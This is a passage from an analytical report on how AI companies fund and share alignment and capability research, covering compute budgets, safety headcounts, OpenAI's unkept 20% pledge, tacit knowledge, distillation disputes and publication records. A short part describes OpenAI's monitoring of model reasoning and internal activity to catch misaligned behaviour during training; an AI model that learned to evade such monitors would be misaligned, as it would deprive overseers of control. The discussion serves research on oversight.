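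OpenAI's spending has since grown. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between R&D and serving customers in 2025, and has committed about $50 billion for computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. These figures imply that computing for R&D cost about $8 billion in 2025.

### Why failed experiments are worth money

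Training reports mostly describe what worked. Hugging Face complains that they leave out the faults and dead ends and make every decision look obvious in hindsight. A rival that only wants to copy the finished model often doesn't need to know about the dead ends, which is why Denain and Wu suggest that a follower who learns what works could reproduce a result for a fraction of the original cost. The failures matter more to someone who wants to build the next model, who will otherwise try many of the same failed ideas.

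Some failures are hard to predict. Adding large numbers of scientific papers to the training data can make a small model worse, even though papers seem like ideal training material. Hugging Face attributes this to their narrow academic style. A team that didn't know about the effect might spend weeks discovering it.

A rough calculation shows what such knowledge could be worth. The SmolLM3 team ran more than 100 ablations, using 115,200 GPU hours. At $2 an hour, that is at most about $2,300 per ablation. If 90 of them had failed, a second team with a list of the failures could save only about $200,000. But OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on R&D compute other than final training runs. If its records let a competitor skip a tenth of such work, the competitor would save about $450 million.

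Hugging Face thinks successful teams stand out by how quickly they train new models. People learn the work by doing it, so a team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that does so every year. Hugging Face also thinks two or three people with enough computing power could now pretrain a model like Llama 3. *A Full Accounting of Models’ GPU Use*, a summary of the Olmo 3 measurements, says that because experiments are costly, people who can tell which ones are worth running are especially valuable. Such judgement is tacit knowledge that a list would not convey, so a rival would probably have to hire the people who have it.

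### People and money for alignment

Much alignment research skips the process above because it starts from a model somebody else has trained. Olmo 3, for example, took 8.34 million GPU hours to produce, and anyone can download it for free. Small groups can therefore do useful work, but they depend on what developers choose to release.

The amount of alignment research is easier to estimate by headcount than by computing power. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022, and another 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. Technical safety is slightly broader than alignment, since it includes some security and forecasting. The technical count includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, together about 15% of the technical total. The larger outside groups include the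 UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 technical staff, and METR, which tests what models can do, with 31.

If the count is right, about 85% of the technical staff work outside the companies that train the leading models. That supports Millidge's assumption that much of the work happens outside, and is well above the half assumed in the previous section's invented example. The company numbers are doubtful, however. They are a self-described intuitive guess based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. Commenters found the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind surprisingly low, and one put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40. The method also misses people who work on safety only part of the time. But the companies would need almost six times as many staff as counted to make up half the total.

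Headcount is a poor measure of output, since a researcher inside a company may have far more computing power and a better model to study, but it is a better measure of growth. In the count, technical safety staff increased by about 21% a year. A commenter who compared this with figures for capability researchers thought that group was growing by 30% to 40%. If so, the safety field is falling behind, the reverse of what Bostrom thought likely in 2017.

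Money for outside researchers comes from philanthropists, governments and the companies themselves. Business Today (2026) reported in February that OpenAI would give $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund that the AI Security Institute created. OpenAI described the fund as one of the largest for independent alignment research. The contribution would barely pay for the single training run in the worked example above. Larger sums are available for broader purposes. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reported that the non-profit that controls OpenAI promised $1 billion in grants over a year, without setting it aside for alignment.

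If each of the 600 technical staff costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, the whole field's payroll would be $180 million, less than 4% of what OpenAI alone spent on R&D compute in 2024. The $300,000 is an assumption, but doubling it would still leave the payroll below 8% of that spending.

A small budget does not by itself show that alignment research is underfunded. If most of the useful work needs only a few chips and a published model, it costs less than capability research for the same progress. OpenAI disputes that premise, arguing that some alignment research depends on frontier models and a lot of computing power, and that independent researchers often find such work difficult. The company has an interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible for research on training methods, where each test may require another training run.

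### The 20% pledge and computing power since

The best-known figure for alignment computing is the 20% of its computing power that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to a new team called Superalignment. Less than a year later, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, Fortune (2024) reported that the company had never fulfilled the pledge. About six people familiar with the team said that the leadership had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, although its total use never came close to 20%.

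This is evidence that a public commitment did not protect alignment research from other demands inside one company. It comes from unnamed sources and doesn't show how much computing power the team received or what other teams spent on related work.

The value of such a pledge also depends on when the company measures its computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 total is about 21,000 chips, or just over 1% of the 2025 total. A company could therefore keep such a pledge while alignment's share of its computing power fell close to zero.

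OpenAI published another 20% figure in August 2026, when it reported that monitoring adds roughly that much to the inference compute it covers, meaning the computing that a model needs to produce its outputs. The company had begun to monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. Software reads the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and classifiers examine the activity inside the model. If they raise an alarm and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work.

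The 20% is relative to the computing power used by the monitored work, not OpenAI's total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not say how much of the total it monitors. If the monitored work used a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, the checks would use the equivalent of 2% of the total. Not all of that would count as research, because running a known check on every training run uses computing power each time but may teach nobody anything new about alignment.

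### Which budget post-training belongs to

Even a company that wanted to publish its alignment spending would first have to decide what counts as alignment. Post-training took about 21% of the GPU hours for the Allen Institute's Olmo 3. All of that would count if alignment includes any tuning of a model's behaviour, but the share could be close to zero if it includes only work such as searching for hidden goals.

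Post-training results don't show how much computing each kind of research uses either. Morrison and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised Olmo 3's scores by 8 to 13 points for following instructions and by 5 to 6 points for complex reasoning. The first gain might count as alignment and the second as capability, but the same computing produced both. Kyutai's logs are also hard to divide, because López-Rauhut and colleagues put ablations for the published paper and safety analyses in a single category, which makes up 11% of the total.

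People who think companies neglect alignment tend to count only work aimed at severe risks as alignment, while companies have reason to count anything that makes a model better behaved. Alignment could look well funded under the broader definition even if companies spent nothing on the research Millidge thinks the market undersupplies.

Inside a company, capability research and alignment research may not be separate activities. OpenAI describes its research as a loop in which teams test improvements at scale, catch bugs and misaligned behaviour during training, and add the ideas that work to a core training run. A failure in any part can delay the rest, so the company has a reason to pay for some of this checking even if it cares only about capabilities.

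## Statistical comparisons and reproductions: how much know-how stays private

Companies pay a great deal to learn how to train models, but the experiment budgets in the previous section don't measure how hard that knowledge is to copy. One way to find out is to watch capable people try to reproduce a result from its written description, as the sociologist Harry Collins did with a laser in the early 1970s.

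### Laboratories that worked from papers

A Canadian defence laboratory built the first TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure, in 1968 and announced it in 1970. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed seven British laboratories that had built one by the summer of 1971 or were still trying. The equipment cost at most about £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Yet Collins found nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, which he called "a very clean result" in a later interview (Fetz and Collins). The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one.

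In Physics Today's *Q&A*, he gives an example of what the papers left out. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire to the electrode too long, and its inductance stopped the laser from working. Visitors to a working laser saw a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode and copied it.

Missing knowledge could also make a job look harder than it was. One laser design came with equations for the shape of the electrodes, and readers assumed they had to follow them precisely. One laboratory could not manage the machining. But another built a working laser with electrodes filed by hand from templates, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

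Researchers withheld some know-how deliberately. They let rivals visit and answered their questions but volunteered nothing, and one described his policy as "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

Collins (2001) later divided what people learn from such visits into five kinds in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*. This table illustrates them with examples from model training that are not from Collins.

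| Kind | Why a paper leaves it out | Possible example in model training |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The author holds it back, or the journal lacks space | A data mixture that gives a company an edge |
| Mismatched salience | The author doesn't realise that readers need telling | A setting that everyone on one team takes for granted |
| Ostensive | Words and pictures convey it badly | How a graph of training error looks before a run fails |
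| Unrecognised | The author doesn't know that it matters | A software quirk that happens to keep training stable |
| Uncognised | Nobody can explain how they do it | A sense of which small results will hold at scale |

Concealed knowledge is secret, while the other four kinds are tacit in the strict sense. Over time, scientists learn to describe some tacit knowledge in writing, as they did with the inductance of the wire, and manufacturers build some into equipment that anyone can buy. Public training software does something similar for AI.

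The laser study covers a few laboratories and a piece of hardware. Software is easier to copy exactly, so more of the know-how in AI may be shared in writing.

### A regression on 809 models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) looks for private know-how statistically. The data cover 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and include their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. If one developer regularly gets better scores than others from the same computing power at about the same time, it probably has something they lack.

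Their equation for each model is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

where y is the score as a fraction, adjusted for lucky guesses. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, a scale on which equal steps make less difference to scores near 0% or 100%. The terms on the right are:

- c, the computing power used to train the model, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The coefficient β is 0.789, so ten times the computing power would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.
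- δ, the effect of the period in which the model came out. This captures shared progress, such as better methods that spread across the field.
- ν, the effect of the developer, measured against a group of small developers. This is the "secret sauce".
- ε, whatever remains, which is specific to the model.

The constant β₀ sets the baseline. Any effect can be converted into an equivalent amount of computing power with

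M = 10^(effect / β)

For the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, δ is 0.692, so a developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times the computing power, or 10^(0.692/0.789), to reach the same score. Microsoft's ν of 1.407 makes it about 61 times as efficient as the small developers, the largest figure Mertens and colleagues highlight. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is 2.3 times as efficient as the small developers.

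Models from the same company also differ widely. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile of ε used its computing power 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of these models had different purposes, but a gap that large suggests that even companies with good recipes get uneven results.

Across all 809 models, computing power explains 32% of the variation in scores, the developer 14% and shared progress about 7%. The other 47% is specific to individual models.

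Computing power matters much more at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to it. They compare the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was trained with nearly 5,000 times as much computation. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Computing power contributed 2.9 to this increase, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3, while GPT-4.5's own inefficiency reduced it by 1.3.

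Know-how matters more for models trained with less computing power. Among the main developers, the computing power needed to score 15% fell by a factor of 50, and shared progress and company-specific effects contributed about equally to the improvement.

If these results are right, a lack of chips is the main thing stopping outsiders from matching the leading models, and Millidge gives too much weight to employees' know-how. But his point about economic incentives becomes more important, because companies can raise the money for those chips by selling products.

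### What the company effect measures

The developer term captures more than skill. Mertens and colleagues say it could reflect good data, private fine-tuning methods, excellent engineering or the use of stronger models as teachers. For example, Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that OpenAI's models had written, so some of Microsoft's 61-fold advantage probably comes from another company's computing power. Nvidia's Minitron 4B, the most efficient model in the 15% comparison, has a similar advantage because Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and using that model to retrain what was left.

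The estimates are least informative for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the companies that matter most here, and none of their effects is statistically significant. The central estimate is that OpenAI uses computing power about ten times as efficiently as the small developers, but the standard error allows for anything from a fifth of their efficiency to about 550 times it. The study therefore cannot show whether OpenAI has much private know-how or none.

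These companies rarely publish parameter counts or training tokens, so the study uses an outside website's estimates for 16 models. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without those models, and computing power remained the largest contributor at the frontier. But the figures in that check are inconsistent. The four contributions sum to 1.2 points of log-odds, while the stated total is 2.5 and the scores imply about 1.8, so the check supports the ranking of the contributions better than their percentages.

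The study has other weaknesses. Many of the models share a base model. On the public leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 entries derive from 211 base models. The main results also depend on one test. On a test of difficult mathematics, shared progress was worth a factor of 11 instead of 7.5, and the gap between models from the same company grew from 41 to 186. The study leaves out reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, and has no data after March 2025.

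The equation also separates computing power from know-how more cleanly than companies can. Using 5,000 times as much computing power without a run failing takes skill, and the data leave out the models that companies abandoned. The variable c covers only the released model's training, so the experiments that produced the recipe don't count as computing power. Some of the apparent effect of scale may therefore come from know-how, and a rival with a large enough experiment budget may be able to buy some of the secret sauce.

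### Copying a closed system

Attempts to reproduce closed systems are more direct evidence. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team with limited public information came close to matching AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers also produced their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first such model. DeepSeek's, called R1, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, compared with perhaps 4 × 10^25 for o1, though the o1 figure is a guess.

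That is much quicker than the spread of the TEA laser. But the comparison makes AI know-how seem to spread more easily than it does, because the well-known AI reproductions are the ones that worked, whereas Collins also visited the laboratories that failed. Outsiders also can't rule out that DeepSeek's staff learned something from talking to people at other companies.

Selling a closed product also reveals that what it does is possible. A physicist told Collins that his laboratory could get helium–neon lasers to work only because everyone knew such lasers could work: "Once you know it will go you can do it." Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. A company that sells access to a reasoning model cannot hide that reasoning models work, so rivals know where to direct their effort.

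Epoch AI points out that even a rival that learned the whole method on release day would need perhaps three months to train its own model. In Gan's model of a race between laboratories, even a six-month head start was valuable, so know-how that leaks within months can still be worth protecting.

Epoch AI mainly asks whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up by being more efficient, and it considers three ways of doing so.

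Companies with fewer chips could invent better methods. DeepSeek has done this more than once, and a company short of chips has a reason to try risky ideas that would greatly reduce the number it needs. But experiments also need chips, and some inventions, including the transformer, bring larger gains to companies that train larger models. Epoch AI thinks the richer companies are more likely to be ahead at inventing methods.

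Smaller companies could copy the leaders through gossip, hiring and public information. But the leaders also learn from others, because they read open research and hire from universities and smaller rivals. MiniMax and Z.ai have large experiment budgets, which suggests that copying has not spared them the work of finding out what succeeds. This is evidence against Millidge's claim that a closed company can do much of its capability work from published papers, or at least suggests that the papers are only a start.

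Epoch AI considers distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, the most promising way to catch up. It guesses that distillation could make up for having several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less.

### Distillation between companies

DeepSeek's own experiments show how much ability distillation can transfer. The company used R1's outputs to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of data, compared with the trillions in an ordinary training set.

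In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. DeepSeek's accounts reportedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade other answers. The grades would supply a reward signal for reinforcement learning.

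The accusations grew during the year. In September Anthropic named seven Chinese developers and attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling models, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that OpenAI traced related activity to more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot, which had previously denied developing its models through distillation.

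Most of this evidence comes from the accusers, who compete with the accused, and Anthropic also uses it to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Neither company has published the server logs. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He calls distillation a common industry technique and sees the accusations as an attempt to hold China back. In The Indian Express' *Is China really stealing AI from American companies?*, Charles O'Neill of Baseten, which also has a commercial interest because it sells access to Chinese models, says that the role of Anthropic's models is exaggerated.

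Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, or about 7,700 for each exchange Anthropic counted. At that length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total just over 1 billion tokens, well under Epoch AI's figure of 4 billion for R1. By this rough measure, distillation from Claude may have helped MiniMax a good deal, but the campaign Anthropic described probably explains little of DeepSeek's progress. Reasoning skills also usually need large-scale reinforcement learning, which a company still has to do itself.

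Distillation transfers ability to the student model, but the student's developer doesn't learn how the teacher's developer chose its data or avoided failed runs. That know-how matters a great deal to a developer who wants to overtake the teacher. It hardly matters to one who wants a competitive product, which supports Millidge's view that API access does more for capabilities than for alignment.

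The defences may also make alignment research harder. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes, because distillers often used them to get access. Companies also have a stronger reason to hide a model's written reasoning, which outside researchers would like to study for signs of misbehaviour. Anthropic says early evidence from its newer safeguards shows a 90–99% fall in the data distillers collect, but it gives no figure for how much honest research the safeguards prevent.

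### Pay, recruitment and the courts

If know-how is in researchers' heads, companies should pay heavily to employ them. Epoch AI puts pay for junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and says the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for living costs. Leading companies also often recruit researchers from one another.

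High pay is weak evidence of private know-how, because costly experiments would make good judgement valuable even if every method in the field were public. A better test is whether a company improves quickly after recruiting many of its rivals' staff. Meta recruited this way when it set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, but in April 2026 Epoch AI thought it was too early to judge the results.

The law does little to stop know-how from moving with people. In California, where many of the leading developers are based, almost all clauses that forbid employees to join a competitor are unenforceable. Trade-secret law protects specific information that a company has kept confidential, but leavers may generally use their skill and experience elsewhere. In the best-known case in the wider AI industry, Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, sued Uber in 2017, alleging that an engineer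 had downloaded about 14,000 documents before leaving to start a company that Uber then bought. The two sides settled during the trial in 2018, and Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million. Because they settled, there was no verdict on how much of the engineer's value lay in the files and how much in what he knew.

The law on distillation is even less settled. Some legal scholars think distillation could breach the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, but The Indian Express reports that US courts have not decided. Copyright may not help, because the distiller copies a model's general behaviour and not its exact words. For now, companies rely mainly on their terms of service and on blocking accounts. The law therefore protects written secrets best, a finished model's abilities less, and tacit knowledge hardly at all, although tacit knowledge may need the least protection because it is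 hard to copy.

### Know-how in alignment research

Alignment researchers must have tacit knowledge too, although Millidge treats it as an advantage for capability research. Someone who has spent years looking for hidden behaviour in models will probably have a sense of which odd results are worth checking. Collins argued that all knowledge, however abstract, rests partly on unwritten rules, and this probably applies to alignment as well.

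It is harder to tell whether alignment know-how has passed from one group to another. Collins chose to study the TEA laser partly because it was obvious whether a laser worked. His later study of sapphire involved measuring how long a crystal rings after being set vibrating. Mistakes nearly always made the crystal look worse than it was, so a good result was hard to get by accident. Mistakes in alignment tests can make a model look safer than it is, because a clumsy search can miss hidden behaviour. A team that copies a published test without the unwritten know-how may never notice that its version doesn't work. Mertens and colleagues could compare developers because hundreds of models had been scored on the same test, but alignment has no equivalent score that most researchers accept.

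This gives know-how a larger role in alignment than Millidge allows, which could strengthen or weaken his conclusion. Company staff who work every day with unreleased models hold some of that know-how, and outsiders will not acquire it from a downloaded model a generation behind. The sapphire case suggests they might acquire it through personal contact. Western groups failed for years to repeat a Russian measurement, and a team at Glasgow University managed it in 1999 only after visiting Moscow and twice hosting a Russian physicist. Placements inside companies might transfer more alignment know-how than published weights do.

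But people acquire tacit knowledge by practising, and most people who practise alignment research work outside the leading companies, so they need models whose internals they can examine and alter. ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a programme in Berkeley that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, resembles the apprenticeship Collins described, and it would be much harder to run without open weights. Capability researchers can learn by training small models from scratch, but such models may show few of the behaviours that alignment researchers want to study. On balance, the need for practice supports Millidge's argument, though nobody has measured how much.

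### Research by AI agents

AI systems that carry out research could change who holds this knowledge. Collins noted that a difficult procedure becomes routine once someone packages it as ready-to-use equipment. A good research agent would do this for much of model training. A customer could ask it to prepare data, launch a run and diagnose faults without knowing how to do any of these things. If companies sell such agents, anyone who can pay will be able to use their engineers' know-how.

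Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers whether companies would sell AI systems that can automate AI R&D. They held the interviews in August and September 2025, mostly with university researchers and current or former employees of leading AI developers. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies to reserve such systems increasingly for internal use. The figure in the results section is lower, at half of the 20 who answered clearly, with another 20% expecting public release. The sample was small, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

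In 12 interviews, researchers said that companies might keep the agents private because selling them would help competitors. In 10, they said that computing power spent on customers would be unavailable for the company's own research, and one thought that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. The main reason for selling, also from 10 interviews, was that companies need revenue and investment and so cannot afford to hold products back. Three people doubted that companies could keep their advantage anyway, because staff move and rivals make the same discoveries. Several expected companies to compromise by selling weaker versions and keeping the best for themselves.

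Fifteen of the researchers distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and many expected agents to find the ideas harder. One student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which is which. If they are right, agents will first make the practical side of training models cheap, while "research taste", the most tacit part, stays with a few people. Those people would become more valuable, since each could direct far more experiments.

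Since those interviews, agents have taken on more of the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the figure needs an independent check. It also doesn't show whether Claude was choosing the important questions or managing well-defined projects that people had chosen.

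Even so, the growth matters for private know-how, because agents that run experiments can record every setting, failure and correction, including details that a person would never think to write down. The company can train its next model on those records. Knowledge that used to leave with an employee would then stay in files and weights, changing from tacit to concealed in Collins's terms. A company can guard it more easily there, but a thief could also copy it whole.

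Alignment researchers inside the company would share these gains, since the same agents can run their experiments. Researchers outside would depend on what the company chose to sell. If the interviewees who expected internal use are right, outside researchers would have to study increasingly capable systems with weaker tools than the systems' developers have, and open weights would only partly make up for that.

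## Publication rules and records: what laboratories share and withhold

Know-how often stays inside a company because nobody has written it down. But someone has to decide whether to release a finished paper, and several developers have explained how they decide. If they share alignment findings and withhold capability findings, outside alignment researchers will have more to build on than outside capability researchers, even when every model is closed.

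### Three companies' rules

The fullest public statement is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which divides the company's research into three areas:

- **Capabilities** research includes making language models more efficient and improving reinforcement learning.
- **Alignment capabilities** research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. RLHF belongs here, as does Constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against written principles.
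- **Alignment science** examines whether models are really aligned and how well the training methods work. Interpretability is the best-known example.

Anthropic says it generally doesn't publish capabilities work because it doesn't want to speed up capabilities progress. The rule is less clear for methods that make a model both safer and easier to sell. Anthropic counts RLHF as safety research, though it acknowledges that alignment capabilities work is often economically valuable.

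In an online discussion of the statement, a reader asked whether Anthropic should also keep some of this work and some interpretability findings private, since designers of new architectures had already drawn on interpretability. A member of Anthropic's staff replied that the company treats no research area as automatically safe to publish, weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and has a formal review for difficult cases. The staff member thought it would be irresponsible to detail what Anthropic considers safe to publish, so outsiders cannot check how it applies the rule.

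OpenAI had described a similar policy in its 2018 Charter. It still published most of its research then, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce its "traditional publishing", and expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. OpenAI later became less open about capabilities. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing safety and the competitive landscape, which OpenAI had not listed in the Charter as a reason for publishing less.

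Google DeepMind's publication rules are known mainly from its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made research harder to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that researchers needed several approvals, and ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that the company refused to release some papers, including some with sensitive information about its Gemini models. DeepMind told the Financial Times that its changes would preserve its teams' ability to publish and contribute to the wider research community. The six-month embargo is compatible with that statement, because it delays papers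 without banning them.

It is harder to establish whether these rules still hold in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their documents online, but an old page is weak evidence of current practice. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, lists five principles for OpenAI and doesn't mention publishing research. He promises that OpenAI will be open about when and why its operating principles change, but he doesn't say whether the Charter's passage on publishing still applies. The evidence for DeepMind is more direct. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, quotes Hassabis, the company's chief executive, as saying in January that, because of commercial pressure, some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore". Hassabis called this a shame but understandable.

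### Industry papers at conferences

The share of empirical papers at leading AI conferences with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since, which is consistent with companies publishing less. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) report this in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, for which they used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024.

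This is weaker evidence of secrecy than it seems. The five conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so companies could have lost share without publishing less. They may also have moved to other outlets. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of leading conference papers funded by large technology companies fell after 2020, and suggests that companies are turning to quicker and cheaper ways of publishing.

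Coakley and colleagues also checked whether each paper documented seven things, including code, public data, the hardware used and the experimental set-up. Companies have an obvious reason to withhold some of these, and until 2017 academic papers usually documented more. From 2018 onwards, papers with industry authors documented more. Over the whole period the two groups were about level. In 378 comparisons, each covering one item at one conference in one year, industry papers did better in 200 and academic papers in 177, a difference that chance could easily produce.

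Coakley and colleagues suggest that selection explains the change. The industry papers still published at conferences may be essentially academic research, or may describe code that no longer gives the company a competitive advantage. A company could therefore document its published work better while keeping more of its other work secret.

Millidge's claim that closed companies can do much of their capability work from published papers depends more on the overall trend than on industry's share of it. The proportion of empirical papers that offer both code and data rose from 11% to 64% over the decade, while the number of papers grew tenfold, so companies that read the literature have far more usable material than in 2014. But the study gives every paper equal weight, and a few papers matter much more than the rest. One was the 2017 paper in which Google researchers introduced the transformer.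 If a company kept the next such idea to itself, conference statistics would hardly change.

### Counts of safety papers

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared what companies and universities publish about generative AI. They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help pick out the papers on safety and reliability, a category much broader than alignment because it also covers bias, policy and problems that appear only once a product is in use.

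| Authors at | Safety and reliability papers | Other generative AI papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 795 | 6,104 | 11.5% |
| Five companies | 383 | 2,157 | 15.1% |

Safety thus makes up a somewhat larger part of the companies' published work than of the universities'. The companies may do proportionately more safety research, or they may simply publish more of what they do. If a company is r times as likely to publish a safety finding as any other finding, then

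safety work ÷ other work = (383 ÷ 2,157) ÷ r

If r were 3, safety would make up only 5.6% of the companies' research. If it were about 1.4, the companies' safety share would equal the universities', assuming that universities publish both kinds of research equally readily. Nobody outside the companies knows r, though the companies' rules suggest that it is above 1. Paper counts therefore cannot show how a company divides its effort.

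Publication records are a guide to which topics companies are willing to write about. Strauss and colleagues found that corporate safety research increasingly concentrates on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or hallucinations. They suspect that companies have little incentive to study or publicise problems that could hurt sales or attract regulation. However, the figure for universities, which have no products to protect, was only 6%. This may be because universities lack data, since only the companies can see how people use a model.

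In a narrower count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about better ways to train models on human feedback and 19 were about interpretability. Only one was about "model organisms", which are models that researchers give a dangerous trait to study it. None were about control, meaning ways to limit the harm that a misaligned model can do.

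Delaney and colleagues knew that companies might have unpublished work in the neglected areas, so they also considered how each kind of research would benefit a company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulation, and the usefulness of its products. They expected companies to have too little incentive to study model organisms, safety problems between several AI systems, and designs that are safe by construction. Feedback training, the largest category, makes products more useful, which fits the economic argument. Interpretability was the second largest although it had few commercial uses at the time, so product value cannot fully explain the ranking.

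The report drew criticism on LessWrong. In a post introducing it there, *IAPS* (2024), Stein-Perlman called counting papers crude because a count ignores quality and can miss valuable work that isn't in a paper. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, estimated that the data missed about half of the company's output in that field. One of the report's researchers explained that the missing papers had no matching keyword in the title and no link from the company's website. The report counted Anthropic's short research updates because Anthropic's website listed them as papers, but it did not count comparable blog posts from Google DeepMind. Differences between companies in such a count can therefore partly reflect how they maintain their websites.

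In the same discussion, one commenter took the small total as strong evidence for Millidge's view that most safety research happens outside the leading laboratories. Stein-Perlman asked how the total could show this, a fair objection because Delaney and colleagues did not count outside work. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, also rejected paper counts, but he judged that outside research had probably contributed more to safety in total.

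A newer automated count does include outsiders. It covers papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the largest machine-learning conferences, and classifies 2,328 of them as AI safety. Researchers at Google DeepMind appear on 107 of these, at OpenAI on 74 and at Anthropic on 51. These add up to 232 papers, or about 10% of the total, and fewer if some papers have authors from more than one of the companies. The method can miss affiliations, and companies release much of their safety work outside conferences, so their share of all safety research is probably higher. Still, the result fits an earlier section's estimate that 85% of technical safety staff work outside the leading developers, and it supports the same premise of Millidge's argument.

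By the same count, safety research rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, so it is growing much faster than other published research. This does not show that alignment research is catching up with capability research, because companies are least likely to submit their most advanced capability work.

### Transparency scores

Companies also decide what to disclose about the models they sell. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores developers on 100 indicators covering topics including training data, model size and how people use the product. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

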